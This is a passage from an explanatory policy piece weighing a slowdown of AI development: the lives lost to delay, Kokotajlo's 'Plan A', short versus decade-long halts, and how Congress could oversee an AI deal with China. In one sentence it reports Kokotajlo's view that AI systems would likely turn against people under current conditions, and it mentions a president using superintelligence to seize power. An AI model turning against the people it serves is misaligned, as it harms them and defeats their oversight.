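Slowing AI development would delay its benefits. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if superintelligence would lead to a cure soon after it arrived, delaying it from 2030 to 2040 could result in tens of millions more deaths. Poorer countries would also wait longer for cheap expertise. Supporters of faster AI are right that planners should weigh these harms as well as the dangers of speed.

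Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. In Plan A, the economy still grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs a few years later. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved from today's level, it would change the world over 20 years as much as the internet did. Much medical progress also has to wait for laboratory work and trials, however capable the software is.

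Whether a delay is justified depends on its length and on how dangerous the alternative is. A two-week halt so that Congress can examine the self-automating project would do patients very little harm. The case for a ten-year delay rests on Kokotajlo's view that making superintelligence safe will take years, and that AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably reject Plan A and still support the two-week halt.

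### Would a slowdown give the president more power?

Slowing AI down might strengthen the officials legislators want to restrain. A president would negotiate the deal with China, intelligence agencies would judge whether China was cheating, and much of their evidence would be secret. Sanders and Casar's department would presumably answer to the president as well. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the Allied staffs of the Second World War. That contact might make the deal work, but Congress would find it very hard to follow.

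The best reply is that some kinds of slowdown make secrecy harder. Kokotajlo proposes requiring companies to publish everything but the model weights, which would let outsiders and Congress "check the AI company's homework". A president would also gain less by controlling one company if its competitors were at a similar level. Kokotajlo adds that presidents can't easily use nuclear weapons to take over their own country, but might use superintelligence to do so. If he is right, continuing at full speed could give a president far more power than enforcing a limit would.

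Congress could also take part in the bargaining. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group of members to observe arms talks with the Soviet Union and question the negotiators. The missile treaty was signed in December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 the following May. Waiting nearly six months for approval would be far too long during a takeoff, but a short halt could begin while senators debated. Members who had followed the talks would also need less time.

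President Trump withdrew from the same treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote. A president could leave an AI deal just as easily, and every company could then speed up again. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the limits into American law as well, so that companies could not speed up until it voted to let them.
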